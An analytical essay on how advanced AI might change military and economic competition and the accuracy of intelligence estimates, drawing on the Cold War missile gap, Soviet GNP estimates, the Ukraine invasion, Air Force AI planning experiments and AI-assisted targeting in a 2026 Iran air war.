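# How advanced AI could change military and economic competition and the reliability of forecasts about rivals

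## How do states and firms judge a rival's strength, and how often are they wrong?

Governments and companies base many of their largest decisions on what they think a competitor can do. A navy considers its rivals' submarines when ordering its own, and a chip maker decides whether to build a factory partly on what it believes about other firms' factories. If artificial intelligence (AI) can plan, do research and make decisions faster than people, a rival might become much stronger without building anything an outsider would notice. How much that would change depends partly on how good these judgements were before advanced AI existed, and on some famous occasions they were very poor.

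A capability estimate is a judgement of what a rival could do, whether or not it intends to. Analysts can count physical objects such as missiles, ships, factories and computer chips, and can recount if they disagree. They have to infer skill, tempo, morale and the state of unfinished research from exercises, past wars, intercepted messages and the occasional spy. They also have to assume how fast the rival's capabilities will change, because a government that orders a warship today wants to know what the rival will have when the ship is ready, perhaps ten years from now.

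Net assessment compares two sides' strengths as they would interact in a contest, because adding up each side's forces does not settle who would win. A thousand tanks count for less if the only road runs through a swamp and the defender has plenty of anti-tank missiles. Much of the purpose of net assessment is deterrence, which means keeping a rival from acting by making it expect failure or unacceptable punishment. For example, a state may fortify a border so heavily that its neighbour gives up on crossing it. Between nuclear powers, deterrence rests mainly on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after suffering a nuclear attack. Missile submarines are the usual example, since an attacker cannot find them to destroy them. Strategists speak of strategic stability when both sides have such submarines and neither sees an advantage in striking first, in a crisis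 or in anticipation of one.

Rivals' estimates of each other can also reinforce each other. In a security dilemma, steps one state takes to protect itself make others feel less safe. For example, a country builds missile defences to protect its cities, and its rival, no longer sure that its missiles would get through, builds more missiles. Each side then has new evidence that the other is dangerous. Some theories of war trace the outbreak of fighting to conflicting estimates of who would win.

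### The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

In August 1957 the Soviet news agency TASS announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that can carry a nuclear warhead from one continent to another. Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, followed within weeks. That December, US intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet Union could have 500 operational ICBMs sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961, according to the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970). Politicians and newspapers compared forecasts like this one with the number of missiles the United States planned to build, and called the difference the missile gap.

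The agencies lowered their numbers over the next two years, though not by nearly enough. Parkinson and Potter (1975), in *Closing the Missile Gap*, an internal CIA history, compared the joint forecast of February 1960 with the number of launchers that analysts later established:

| Date | Actual launchers | Joint forecast | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
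| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The low end of the joint range assumed the output of one missile plant, and the high end the output of two. In the State Department's published *National Intelligence Estimate*, every member of the US Intelligence Board calls a force of more than 200 missiles by mid-1961 unlikely. The members had considered how far their range might be too low, but not that it might be too high.

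Sherman Kent, who chaired the board that drafted the US intelligence estimates, wrote in February 1961 that the agencies had detected virtually all successful Soviet launches and could work out the Soviet ICBM's range, guidance and likely warhead. But he called the evidence on production and deployment "fragmentary and equivocal". He would have preferred to give no numbers, but felt he had to because the ICBM was the one threat the United States had no answer to.

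By April 1960, a working group had examined about 95 possible Soviet missile launch sites and could confirm only the test range. Roland Inlow, who ran the CIA's guided missiles branch, reasoned from American experience that a large deployment would take up to 500,000 construction workers, and nobody had found any sign of them. Air Force intelligence replied that the collectors were missing the evidence. It had some reason to think so, since American spy planes had never photographed large areas of the Soviet Union, and most estimators accepted some version of this argument. According to the CIA review, they decided that a lack of firm evidence of launchers did not show that there were none.

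Institutional interests also influenced estimates. In an August 1960 estimate, the Air Force forecast 700 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1963, the CIA director 400, and the Army and Navy 200. The document contained 36 dissenting footnotes, which Parkinson and Potter connect with the services' short-term interests. British analysts had much the same raw intelligence, but they were more accurate about ICBMs and did badly on Soviet medium-range missiles, so much of the disagreement must have come from assumptions.

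Part of the dispute was over whether to estimate what the Soviets could build or what they intended to build. In 1959 the defence secretary testified that the Soviets could soon have a three-to-one lead in missiles. A year later his successor, Thomas Gates, told Congress that there was no gap, because analysts now looked at what the Soviets intended to do rather than what they could do. Senator Lyndon Johnson reasonably wanted to know why the measure had changed, since the force the Soviets could build in 1960 was very different from the one they had decided to build.

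Better counting ended the dispute over the missile gap. The first usable satellite photographs of the Soviet Union came back in August 1960. In 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence who spied for Britain and the United States, told his handlers that the gap was a hoax and that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was exaggerating Soviet strength. The first Soviet ICBM needed enormous support facilities and a super-cold fuel that crews could not keep in the missile for long. *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961) concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of these missiles and wait for a better model. It cut the estimate of current launchers to between 10 and 25 and forecast 75 to 125 for mid-1963. The Air Force dissented again, forecasting about 250. The actual number was 91.

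The error was large enough to change whether a Soviet surprise attack seemed plausible. American nuclear bases were "soft", meaning unprotected against a nearby nuclear explosion, and the CIA thought a Soviet build-up of the expected size would put them in great danger in 1961. The columnist Joseph Alsop, who had insistently warned of a missile gap, wrote that September that 200 missiles would have been just about enough for the Soviets to consider a surprise attack, but that the well under 50 in the new estimate were not nearly enough. For four years, American officials had doubted that their nuclear forces could survive a Soviet attack and retaliate, because they had overestimated Soviet missile numbers.

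### The size of the Soviet economy

Analysts can eventually check an estimate of a rival's missile count against the true number. There may be no correct figure for the size of the Soviet economy, and the debate over it continued after the Soviet Union collapsed.

The CIA's 1959 forecast of Soviet growth extended a trend that stopped within a few years. Allen Dulles, the CIA director, told a congressional committee that year that if Soviet industry kept growing at 8 or 9 per cent a year, the gap with the United States would be "dangerously narrowed" by 1970. John F. Kennedy used the issue in the 1960 presidential campaign. In January 1964, the CIA reported that Soviet economic growth had fallen below 2.5 per cent in 1962 and 1963. Bad harvests explained much of the drop, but the recovery was limited. *Assessing Soviet Economic Performance During the Cold War* (Trachtenberg, 2018) quotes a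 specialist who had expected some slowdown but found its suddenness "like a horse going lame".

The later and angrier dispute was about the size of the Soviet economy. Gross national product (GNP) is the total value of what a country produces in a year, and comparing two countries' GNP requires a common set of prices. Suppose the Soviet Union made many lathes and few cars, and America the reverse. Soviet output might come to a quarter of America's or a half, depending on how many cars a lathe was worth, and that differed between Soviet and American prices. According to a CIA history of the agency's economic work, Soviet GNP in 1955 was 26.8 per cent of American GNP when both were valued in rubles, and 53.4 per cent when both were valued in dollars. The agency usually quoted the geometric mean, the square root of the two numbers multiplied together, which was 37.8 per cent.

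Neither underlying figure was a mistake. The dollar figure roughly measures how well each country could produce the Soviet mix of goods, and the ruble figure how well each could produce the American mix. Yuri Dikhanov, an economist at the World Bank, has argued that the choice between dollar and ruble prices can change a comparison considerably more than hidden military spending or differences in quality can. A reader who saw only the geometric mean would not have known there was a choice of prices.

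CIA analysts used the same method with better price data to put Soviet GNP at 60 per cent of the American level in 1976 and 55 per cent in 1983. They called these ratios an upper bound. After the Soviet collapse, Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, who wanted to abolish the CIA, charged that the agency had estimated the economy at about three times its real size and missed its decline. He said the error was costly because the United States had borrowed heavily to arm against a country that was falling apart.

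The CIA did report the Soviet economy's slowdown, contrary to the charge that it missed the decline. A declassified CIA paper, *USSR: Trends in Gross National Product* (1987), puts average Soviet growth at over 4 per cent a year from 1960 to 1975 and a little above 2 per cent after that. Outside economists who reviewed the agency's work for the House intelligence committee in 1991 found it hard to believe that anyone could read its annual public reports and conclude that the Soviet economy was booming. The economic historian Angus Maddison, in *Measuring the Performance of a Communist Command Economy* (1998), thought the agency's growth estimates particularly good.

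The critics had a stronger case on size. Douglas MacEachin, who ran the CIA's Soviet office from 1984 to 1989, has an interest in defending the agency, and he does so in *CIA Assessments of the Soviet Union*. But he concedes that his colleagues almost certainly failed to allow fully for the poor quality of Soviet goods, and that they published a single figure of about 60 per cent when the ruble and dollar results were more than 25 points apart. He also explains the agency's most embarrassing number, a 1987 *World Factbook* entry that showed East Germans producing $100 more per head than West Germans. Two offices had converted the two currencies by different methods. Another CIA handbook, which used one method for both, put West Germany 32 per cent ahead.

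Trachtenberg concludes that the CIA's ratios were probably too high, but by much less than Moynihan said, which seems about right. In *Soviet Economy* (1991), the GAO, Congress's auditor, recommended that the CIA publish a range instead of a single figure. The GAO later closed the recommendation as not implemented, explaining that the Soviet Union no longer existed.

The agency's analysts could not forecast politics from the economic data. In one paper they expected the slowdown to continue but thought it unlikely to lead to widespread unrest or significant liberalisation by 1990. According to the CIA history, most of the paper's predictions were inaccurate. The analysts did better closer to the event, warning in April 1991 that a coup was possible, four months before one was attempted in Moscow.

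### Russia's invasion of Ukraine, 2022

American intelligence agencies correctly predicted that Vladimir Putin would order an invasion of Ukraine but misjudged what would follow, according to PBS's *U.S. intelligence agencies review what they got wrong on Russia's invasion* (2022). Officials told The Intercept (2022) that the agencies had expected Kyiv to fall in a week or two at most. The CIA was already planning covert support for the guerrilla war it expected after a Ukrainian defeat, but Kyiv did not fall.

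Russia's leaders made the same mistake, despite having far better access to their own army. CIA director William Burns said in March 2022 that Russia had planned on capturing Kyiv within two days (Michigan Public, 2022). After nearly two weeks, Russian troops still had not encircled the city.

Before the war in Ukraine, analysts had reasonably good figures for each side's equipment and manpower. Russia had 900,000 active-duty troops to Ukraine's 209,000, and 1,857 combat aircraft to Ukraine's 160, according to a foreword by the military historian Hew Strachan that the National Institute for Public Policy (2024) reprinted. Later criticism has mostly been about how analysts got from these figures to a forecast.

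Analysts went wrong partly because they counted the wrong forces. The Russian force on Ukraine's border numbered about 175,000 at the end of 2021, which was smaller than Ukraine's active-duty army, and it had to cover a front of roughly 1,000 kilometres. Analysts had also paid little attention to what Ukraine had learned in eight years of fighting in the Donbas, its eastern region. British officers training Ukrainian units in the country wrote reports, but Strachan writes that Britain's defence ministry treated these as records of defence diplomacy and did not pass them to the people assessing the balance of forces.

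Strachan also blames mirror-imaging, the assumption that a rival will fight the way you would. Western commentators expected a "shock and awe" air campaign, which was American doctrine and had happened in Iraq in 2003. They took too little account of the terrain north of Kyiv, where forest and standing water forced Russian columns onto the roads. They also had no good way to measure the will to fight. Lieutenant General Scott Berrier, head of the Pentagon's intelligence agency, told the Senate that he had questioned the Ukrainians' will and that this had been "a bad assessment on my part".

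Other causes were inside the Russian army and hard for outsiders to see. An analyst at CNAS (2022), a Washington think tank, lists corruption, falsified reports and an initial war plan that ignored Russian doctrine and had no single overall commander. Studying Russian exercises closely might have made forecasts worse, because the army did not fight as it had practised.

Eliot Cohen and Phillips O'Brien argue in *The Russia-Ukraine War*, a 2024 study with a foreword by Strachan, that pessimism about Ukraine's chances restricted military aid before the invasion and made allies slow to send advanced weapons after it. If they are right, bad forecasts further weakened the weaker side. One response, made in The National Interest's *Why Did the Experts Fail to Predict Russia's Invasion of Ukraine?* (2024), is that wars are inherently hard to predict, and Strachan himself allows that some of the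 pre-war predictions looked better by the third year of fighting. These are good defences of the forecasters' errors but weaker defences of their certainty, which Cohen and O'Brien find hardest to excuse.

The 2022 forecast erred in both directions, overrating Russia and underrating Ukraine. The Soviet estimates have a similar split, with output probably too high and the chance of upheaval too low. These three cases can't show how often estimates are wrong, because they are famous for having gone wrong. A fair sample would include many unremarkable estimates that were roughly correct. The same files contain good estimates of the slowdown in Soviet growth, a good launcher forecast for 1963, and a good estimate of the number of Soviet medium-range missiles, which the 1961 evidence strongly supported. All of these concerned things that analysts could count or follow over many years. The warning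 of the 2022 invasion looks like an exception because it was about an intention, but analysts could count the 175,000 troops on the border.

### Firms, and the Pentagon's view of China

Companies read a competitor's accounts, patents, price lists and job advertisements, talk to shared customers and suppliers, and buy its products to take them apart. The CIA also bought Soviet goods and asked American manufacturers to appraise them. Firms can see a listed rival's audited figures because stock exchange rules require their publication, whereas intelligence agencies rarely get such figures. Firms still have to infer a rival's next product, the true cost of making it and the quality of its engineers. They have no duty to release their old forecasts, so outsiders know much less about how often those forecasts are wrong than they do for intelligence agencies.

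The US Defense Department's annual report on China's armed forces is the best-known public estimate of a rival today, and it combines the same kinds of information as the estimates of 1960. *China's military buildup makes US increasingly vulnerable, DOD says* (Noury, 2025) summarises the December 2025 edition, in which the Pentagon expects China to add six aircraft carriers by 2035, for a total of nine against America's eleven. Spending is easier to hide than carriers, and the Pentagon notes a "broad consensus" that China's announced defence budget leaves some of it out. China's progress in AI is harder to estimate than its carrier fleet or its defence spending.

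The Pentagon's forecast of China's nuclear arsenal depends most on an assumption about how fast China will add warheads. The Pentagon estimated China's stockpile in the low 600s at the end of 2024 and noted that production had slowed, but still expected more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. China would have to add roughly 65 to 80 a year to reach that total.

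## Do AI systems plan faster and more reliably than human staff?

Analysts have to infer how well a rival can plan. AI tools already produce military plans much faster than people do. On narrow tasks, where an expert can check each answer, the tools have been about as accurate as people, and in one experiment the best tool was much more accurate. There is very little public evidence on whether the tools plan better than people in a long contest against an opponent.

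### The three DASH experiments

Many of the published figures come from three experiments, called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), that the US Air Force ran in Las Vegas in 2025. The Air Force has divided the work of command into 52 choices, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, and each experiment covered one part of that work. Software teams built tools for that part, and air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight, tried them.

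| Experiment | Task | Speed | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1, April 2025 | Decide which actions are possible and desirable | Decisions seven times faster with software | Errors on par with people |
| DASH-2, July 2025 | Match weapons to a target | Software: ten plans in about 8 seconds. People: three in about 16 minutes | Officially on par with people |
| DASH-3, September 2025 | Produce full courses of action | Software: under a minute. People: about 19 minutes | Best tool: 97% viable. People: 48% |

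Four companies and an Air Force coding team took part in DASH-1 alongside American and Canadian battle managers. Henley (2025), who writes for Air Force public affairs, reports the results in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*. The battle managers worked through one scenario with only their usual tools, then a similar one with the new software. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as the people had alone and produced three times as many valid solutions. Some of the gain may have come from practice, since the run with software always came second. A cleaner test would have had half the crews start with the software.

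For DASH-2, six companies and a team of Air Force engineers had two weeks to build software that picks the best available weapon for a target. A single strike can require weapons on two aircraft, an intelligence aircraft to support them and a data link, and finding all of these takes people time. The scenario also included Navy destroyers, Army missile-defence batteries and satellites, and several battle managers found this mix challenging.

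Major General Robert Claude, who works on the programme, gave reporters the speeds in the table. He also said some of the machine-generated plans would not work, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). He said in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* that the software might, for example, choose an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud. Errors like this are harder to catch than absurd ones because the reviewer has to know how the weapon finds its target.

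The official account, Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, describes the software as about as accurate as people. That is compatible with the general's remarks if people's plans also failed fairly often, but the account gives no human error rate. One company's recommendations were valid about 70 per cent of the time. Officers predicted, but had not shown, that a single fix would have raised this above 90 per cent.

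In DASH-3, software from seven teams competed with American, Canadian and British personnel to produce courses of action, which are plans that assign particular forces to particular tasks to solve a stated problem. The problems included planning an air strike, finding new bases for aircraft after their own were attacked, and protecting a Navy ship that had broken down and was drifting. According to Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the best tool's plans were viable about twice as often as the people's.

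### What the 400-fold speed-up measures

Breaking Defense correctly calculated from the general's figures that the DASH-2 software planned about 400 times faster than people. People took 16 minutes to produce three plans, or 320 seconds per plan, while the software took 8 seconds to produce ten, or 0.8 seconds per plan. This comparison counts every plan equally, although a commander will carry out only one. The wait for a set of plans fell from 16 minutes to 8 seconds, a 120-fold improvement.

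Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, told DefenseScoop that recommendations arrived sixteen times faster in the same experiment, a much lower figure. One battle manager said the whole process took about ten minutes without software. At sixteen times that speed, it would take just under 40 seconds, so Ohlund's figure may include the time a person took to review the options and choose one.

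A careful check would take longer still. If an officer needs five minutes to confirm that a machine plan would work, the job takes a little over five minutes instead of 16, which is about three times as fast. Making the software a thousand times faster would save only another eight seconds.

Generating more solutions doesn't necessarily help. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. A person reading one tool's full output in an hour would have about 0.6 seconds for each solution. People would have to rely on the software's ranking, so the quality of the ranking matters more than the number of solutions.

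The gain seems to shrink as the task gets larger. In May 2026 the Air Force chained three tools together. The first identified what was happening, the second matched forces to it, and the third wrote courses of action. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* quotes Captain Adam Sochia, an air battle manager, as saying his team could now finish five or six taskings in the 50 minutes to an hour that one used to take. The Air Force was still analysing the data and gave no accuracy figure.

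Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, an advertisement for the company's own software, promises a 36 per cent cut in planning time at a large regional command, which would make planning about 1.6 times as fast. The tools compared here do different work, but a smaller gain for planning as a whole than for a single step is plausible, because once software does one step in seconds, the other steps take up nearly all the remaining time.

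### Testing the 97 per cent

The 97 per cent figure in DASH-3 is for the best of seven tools, and Henley gives no scores for the other six. Reporting only the top score tends to overstate how good that tool is. If seven equally good tools each made 30 plans, and each plan had an 85 per cent chance of being viable, the highest score would average about 93 per cent through luck alone. Luck can't explain most of a 49-point lead over people, but the top tool would probably do somewhat worse if the test were repeated.

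Preparation may explain more of the lead. The winning company had standardised all the data in the briefing, adjusted every spreadsheet and translated the written passages for its software, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). A wartime staff would have to do the same with reports that are late, contradictory or false.

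The people were also working well outside their training. Most knew air operations, but they had an hour to solve problems involving ships, satellites and electronic warfare. They had about 20 pages of documents to read beforehand, and they often forgot or misremembered the contents under pressure. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The experiment also used unclassified imitations of the networks and weapons data the participants normally use. Their 48 per cent is therefore a poor guide to how an experienced staff does on a familiar problem.

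But the software had the same briefing and no military education, and tired people do face unfamiliar problems in war. Good software seems to have a large advantage when there is a lot of new information and little time to absorb it. DASH-3 doesn't show whether that advantage remains when the people know their job and have a day to think.

The Air Force evaluated the plans itself, and it has a stake in the answer because it hopes to buy tools like these. Henley's account omits the criteria for a viable plan, the number of plans, and whether the judges knew which ones came from software. The published figures are also inconsistent. A fall from 19 minutes to under one is a cut of about 95 per cent or more, but Ohlund described the software as up to 90 per cent faster. He also acknowledged to Breaking Defense that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

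Generating courses of action is also only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's method for producing a plan that forces can carry out. If software got each step right 97 per cent of the time, and any error spoiled the plan, about two-thirds of its plans would be usable. On the same assumption, people who got each step right 48 per cent of the time would almost never produce a working plan. Both estimates are too pessimistic because staffs catch and repair mistakes along the way, so noticing errors may matter as much as avoiding them. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH-3, described some of the software's plans as about "80% solutions" that gave people something to build on.

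### What an opponent would change

The DASH-3 tools accounted for fuel, timing, routes and the mix of forces. An expert can check most of that against tables of aircraft and weapons. Plans that involve an opponent are harder to check, because the best plan depends partly on what the opponent expects. Suppose two routes to a target are workable and the software always picks the shorter one. A defender who notices will put missiles along it, and the longer route becomes the better choice even though nothing in the tables has changed.

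Viability scores don't measure how a plan would fare against a real enemy. DASH-2 used what one of its organisers called a generic contest between a red and a blue side, and the published results include ratings of the recommendations but not which side won. In DASH-3 the organisers added weather by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. A real enemy would also jam radios, set up decoys and feed the planners false information.

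The Air Force has started working on the problem. Ohlund said that experiments in 2026 were moving beyond "simple, reactive scenarios" to game theory and problems with no perfect answer. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, the official account of the latest experiment, reports that software can speed up work but includes no scores.

Software might be very good at planning. It can examine more of an opponent's possible replies than human staff can, and it can choose at random among several good plans, which makes it hard to predict. Programs have long beaten the best human players at chess, Go and poker, but those games have fixed rules and a final score. Opponents can also get the same tools. CBS News reported in *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military* that an Iran-linked adversary used Claude, a language model made by the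 American company Anthropic, to try to target US naval forces.

### Targeting in the Iran war

The United States and Israel began an air campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026. American planners made heavy use of Palantir's Maven Smart System, software that combines intelligence from many sources. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that it helped them identify the most important targets and choose weapons. Maven ran with Claude, and together they suggested hundreds of targets, ranked them by importance and gave their coordinates, according to a Washington Post report quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*.

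US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 38-day air war, which CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. By the end of the air war, they had carried out 13,000 strikes, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*.

It is hard to know how much of the tenfold increase came from the software, because the number of strikes also depends on how many aircraft and bombs are within range and how many targets the staff had prepared before the war. Strikes averaged about 340 a day over the whole air war, a third of the first day's number, as one would expect if many of the early targets were ready in advance. Still, it would be surprising if Maven had contributed little, since commanders kept using it under wartime pressure and usage rose sharply.

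There is less evidence about reliability, and it is more mixed. On the first day of the war, a strike on a primary school in Minab killed over 170 people, most of them students. Klare cites a New York Times report that an investigation found the United States responsible. The finding doesn't establish whether software or people put the school on the target list. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, reports a Ukrainian drone developer's view that the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare.

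Maven's earlier record gives some reason for doubt. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a study by the monitoring group Airwars of the software's early use in Somalia, found that civilian harm increased after the software arrived, with no evidence that the software had reduced it. That doesn't prove the software caused the increase. However, Lieutenant General Michael Conley, the head of Air Force special operations, credits an AI tool with having "saved a lot of aircraft" in the Iran campaign (Seck, 2026). Comparing Maven with a human staff would require knowing how many of its suggested targets were wrong, and how many targets were wrong when people chose them without it.

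Despite the pace of the war's first day, Iran was still striking at American forces in the region nearly nine months later, and the Strait of Hormuz was effectively under blockade, according to O'Connor (2026) in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

The war is weak evidence that AI is bad at strategy, because nobody used Maven to decide whether to start the war or how to end it. O'Connor's former officials think the systems mostly worked as programmed. The war does show that a military can greatly speed up its targeting and still fail to achieve a decisive result against a weaker opponent.

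### General measures of AI agents

Outside the military, the most careful measurements of AI agents concern software and AI research. The evaluation group METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that public models now reach up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, up from about an hour in March 2025. The horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

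A horizon of 27 hours doesn't mean that the model works for 27 hours, though people often read it that way. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The definition also allows the model to fail half the time, which would be far too often for someone planning air strikes.

The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That would put the top figure anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours, and even the low end is far above the level of early 2025.

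OpenAI's figures for its own staff's work show that its agents' success varies widely by task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the agents completed, without human help, 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

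Programmers can test that kind of code by running it, so being able to check an answer does not guarantee a high success rate. If the same company's agents can be three times as successful at one part of a job as at another, a high DASH score for writing courses of action is weak evidence of how well AI would do the other 12 steps of a military plan.

Models did worse when METR gave them tasks that require judgement. It asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. Two tasks are a small sample, and neither is much like planning a campaign, but one plausible reason for the weakness would also apply to campaigns. Developers have made models good at coding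 and mathematics by training them on problems whose answers a computer can check, and they have no such check for work where success is hard to define or slow to appear. A campaign's outcome may take months to appear and depends on much besides the plan.

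## Why would better planning make estimates of a rival unreliable?

Most military estimates combine a count of a rival's forces with an assumption about how well the rival will use them. Analysts can often keep the same assumption for years, because the skill of a military staff and the pace of research have usually changed slowly. If AI changes them quickly, an analyst could count every ship correctly and still be badly wrong about what the rival can do. This could happen whenever the rival's planning software is better than the analyst assumes, even if it isn't superhuman.

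### The same forces achieve more

Suppose an air force works in 24-hour cycles. Its staff plans for 8 hours, and its crews spend the other 16 arming the aircraft, flying the missions and assessing the damage. If software makes planning twenty times faster, planning takes 0.4 hours and the whole cycle takes 16.4 hours. The air force then completes 24 ÷ 16.4 = 1.46 cycles in the time that one used to take, so its tempo rises by about 46 per cent. Even instant planning would raise it by only 50 per cent, because the other 16 hours remain.

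A gain of 46 per cent is still large. A hundred aircraft would fly as many missions as 146 did before, but a satellite photograph would still show only a hundred.

To correct for this, an analyst needs to know how much of the cycle planning takes up, and outsiders rarely know this. The 8-hour figure is only an illustration. If planning had taken 2 of the 24 hours, the same software would raise tempo by 9 per cent, and if it had taken 16, by about 170 per cent. Many staffs also write tomorrow's plan while aircraft carry out today's, so faster planning might not raise their tempo at all, although their plans would use more recent information.

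The Iran air war shows how uncertain the correction is. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, put the tempo of the first day at more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, whereas CSIS found a tenfold increase when it compared the war with the years before Maven. Neither figure isolates the software's effect, so an analyst adjusting a count of American aircraft for Maven could defend multiplying it by two, by ten, or by much less than either.

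The number of strikes is also a poor measure of results. A force that hits twice as many targets gains less than it seems to if more of them are the wrong ones. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence that Maven made targeting more accurate.

AI may also change how much each item in a count is worth. Burdette (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a report for the research organisation RAND, considers how AI could affect quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber attack against cyber defence. If AI shifted the balance between quantity and quality, an analyst comparing one destroyer with several hundred drones would need a new estimate of their relative value. The CIA had the same problem when comparing Soviet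 lathes with American cars, although it had price lists to work from.

### Software leaves nothing to photograph

In 1960 the CIA's missile specialist could cite the absence of construction workers as evidence about missile deployment. A new version of a planning program leaves no such visible evidence. An armed force can install it on thousands of computers overnight without changing how its airfields look. A data centre is easy to photograph, but the photograph won't show whether it is running last year's model or this year's.

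Armed forces have updated the software in radars and aircraft for decades. Those updates mostly changed one kind of equipment at a time, whereas a general-purpose model does many jobs. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, observes that models have tended to improve at mathematics, coding, writing and other tasks at the same time. An analyst who misses one new model may therefore underestimate both a rival's planning and its hacking, and the errors will add up instead of cancelling out. The paper also allows for "spiky" AI, which is extraordinarily good in a few narrow areas. In that case, an analyst who saw a rival's model do badly at one task could infer little about how well it does others.

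The updates can come often. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 requires the department to adopt frontier models, the most capable available, within 30 days of their release. In May the department raised the number of companies that may supply such models to its most secret networks from one to eight. Foreign analysts can read about both decisions, but they will find it much harder to learn whether a particular headquarters uses the models well. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the Pentagon missed its own July deadline for the first demonstrations of its main AI projects, so a rival that assumed the 30-day rule was being met would probably overestimate American forces.

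A rival's capability can change even without an update to its AI models. Models that reason before they answer can solve harder problems when they use more computing power for each problem. The same model might fail in a peacetime exercise with little computing power and succeed in a war, when the government gives it a whole data centre.

Secret models are the hardest to estimate. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) judges models that a developer uses only internally to be harder to monitor than public ones, and suggests learning about them through hacking, spies, leaks and whistleblowers. Satellites and a well-placed spy both helped correct the missile gap estimate. Satellites would help less with software, so estimates would have to rely mostly on spies.

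A state can also be wrong about its own forces. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, write that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles". They add that after a secret cyberattack, one side could enter a confrontation without knowing that an enemy had compromised its systems. That state would overrate its forces even though it could inspect them freely.

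### How quickly an estimate ages

A year-old count of something that grows slowly is nearly as accurate as a new one. If China adds 65 to 80 nuclear warheads a year to a stockpile in the low 600s, last year's figure is too low by a little over a tenth.

AI capability has been growing much faster. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, AI time horizons double 3.3 times a year, so an analyst who relies on last year's figure would underestimate them by a factor of about ten. With a doubling time of seven months, the factor would be about three.

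An analyst who knows how fast a rival's models are improving can correct for it, but may not know the rate for secret models. Suppose the analyst can't tell whether a rival's time horizon doubles every 3.6 months or every seven. The two corrected estimates differ by a factor of three after one year and a factor of nine after two, so regular updates would help more than a better correction formula.

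The tenfold error applies to time horizon, which is only one input to the estimate, and analysts don't yet know how to convert it into military strength. A rival whose models could handle tasks ten times as long after a year would not necessarily be ten times stronger. METR's tasks mostly involve software and have no enemy in them, and a longer time horizon doesn't make tanks faster. It may not even improve planning much. If every job in a headquarters takes a person less than a day, and a model can already do day-long jobs, the headquarters gains nothing from a model that can do ten-day ones. But a small increase could matter a great deal if it let the model finish a whole plan instead of most of one.

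### Research outruns the plans made for it

A navy that orders a submarine has to guess how good other countries will be at finding submarines decades later. The United States plans twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles. Pruet and colleagues ask what would happen if AI sped up progress in undersea sensing tenfold by 2030.

Ten years of progress at ten times the old rate equals a century at the old rate, so by 2040 sensing would have reached the level that planners using the old rate expected in 2130. The last of the twelve submarines would not yet have gone on its first deployment. According to the paper, this level is fifty years beyond the one expected when the submarines retire, which implies retirement in about 2080. At that rate of progress, sensing would reach the 2080 level in 2035, only four years after the first submarine is due to be finished.

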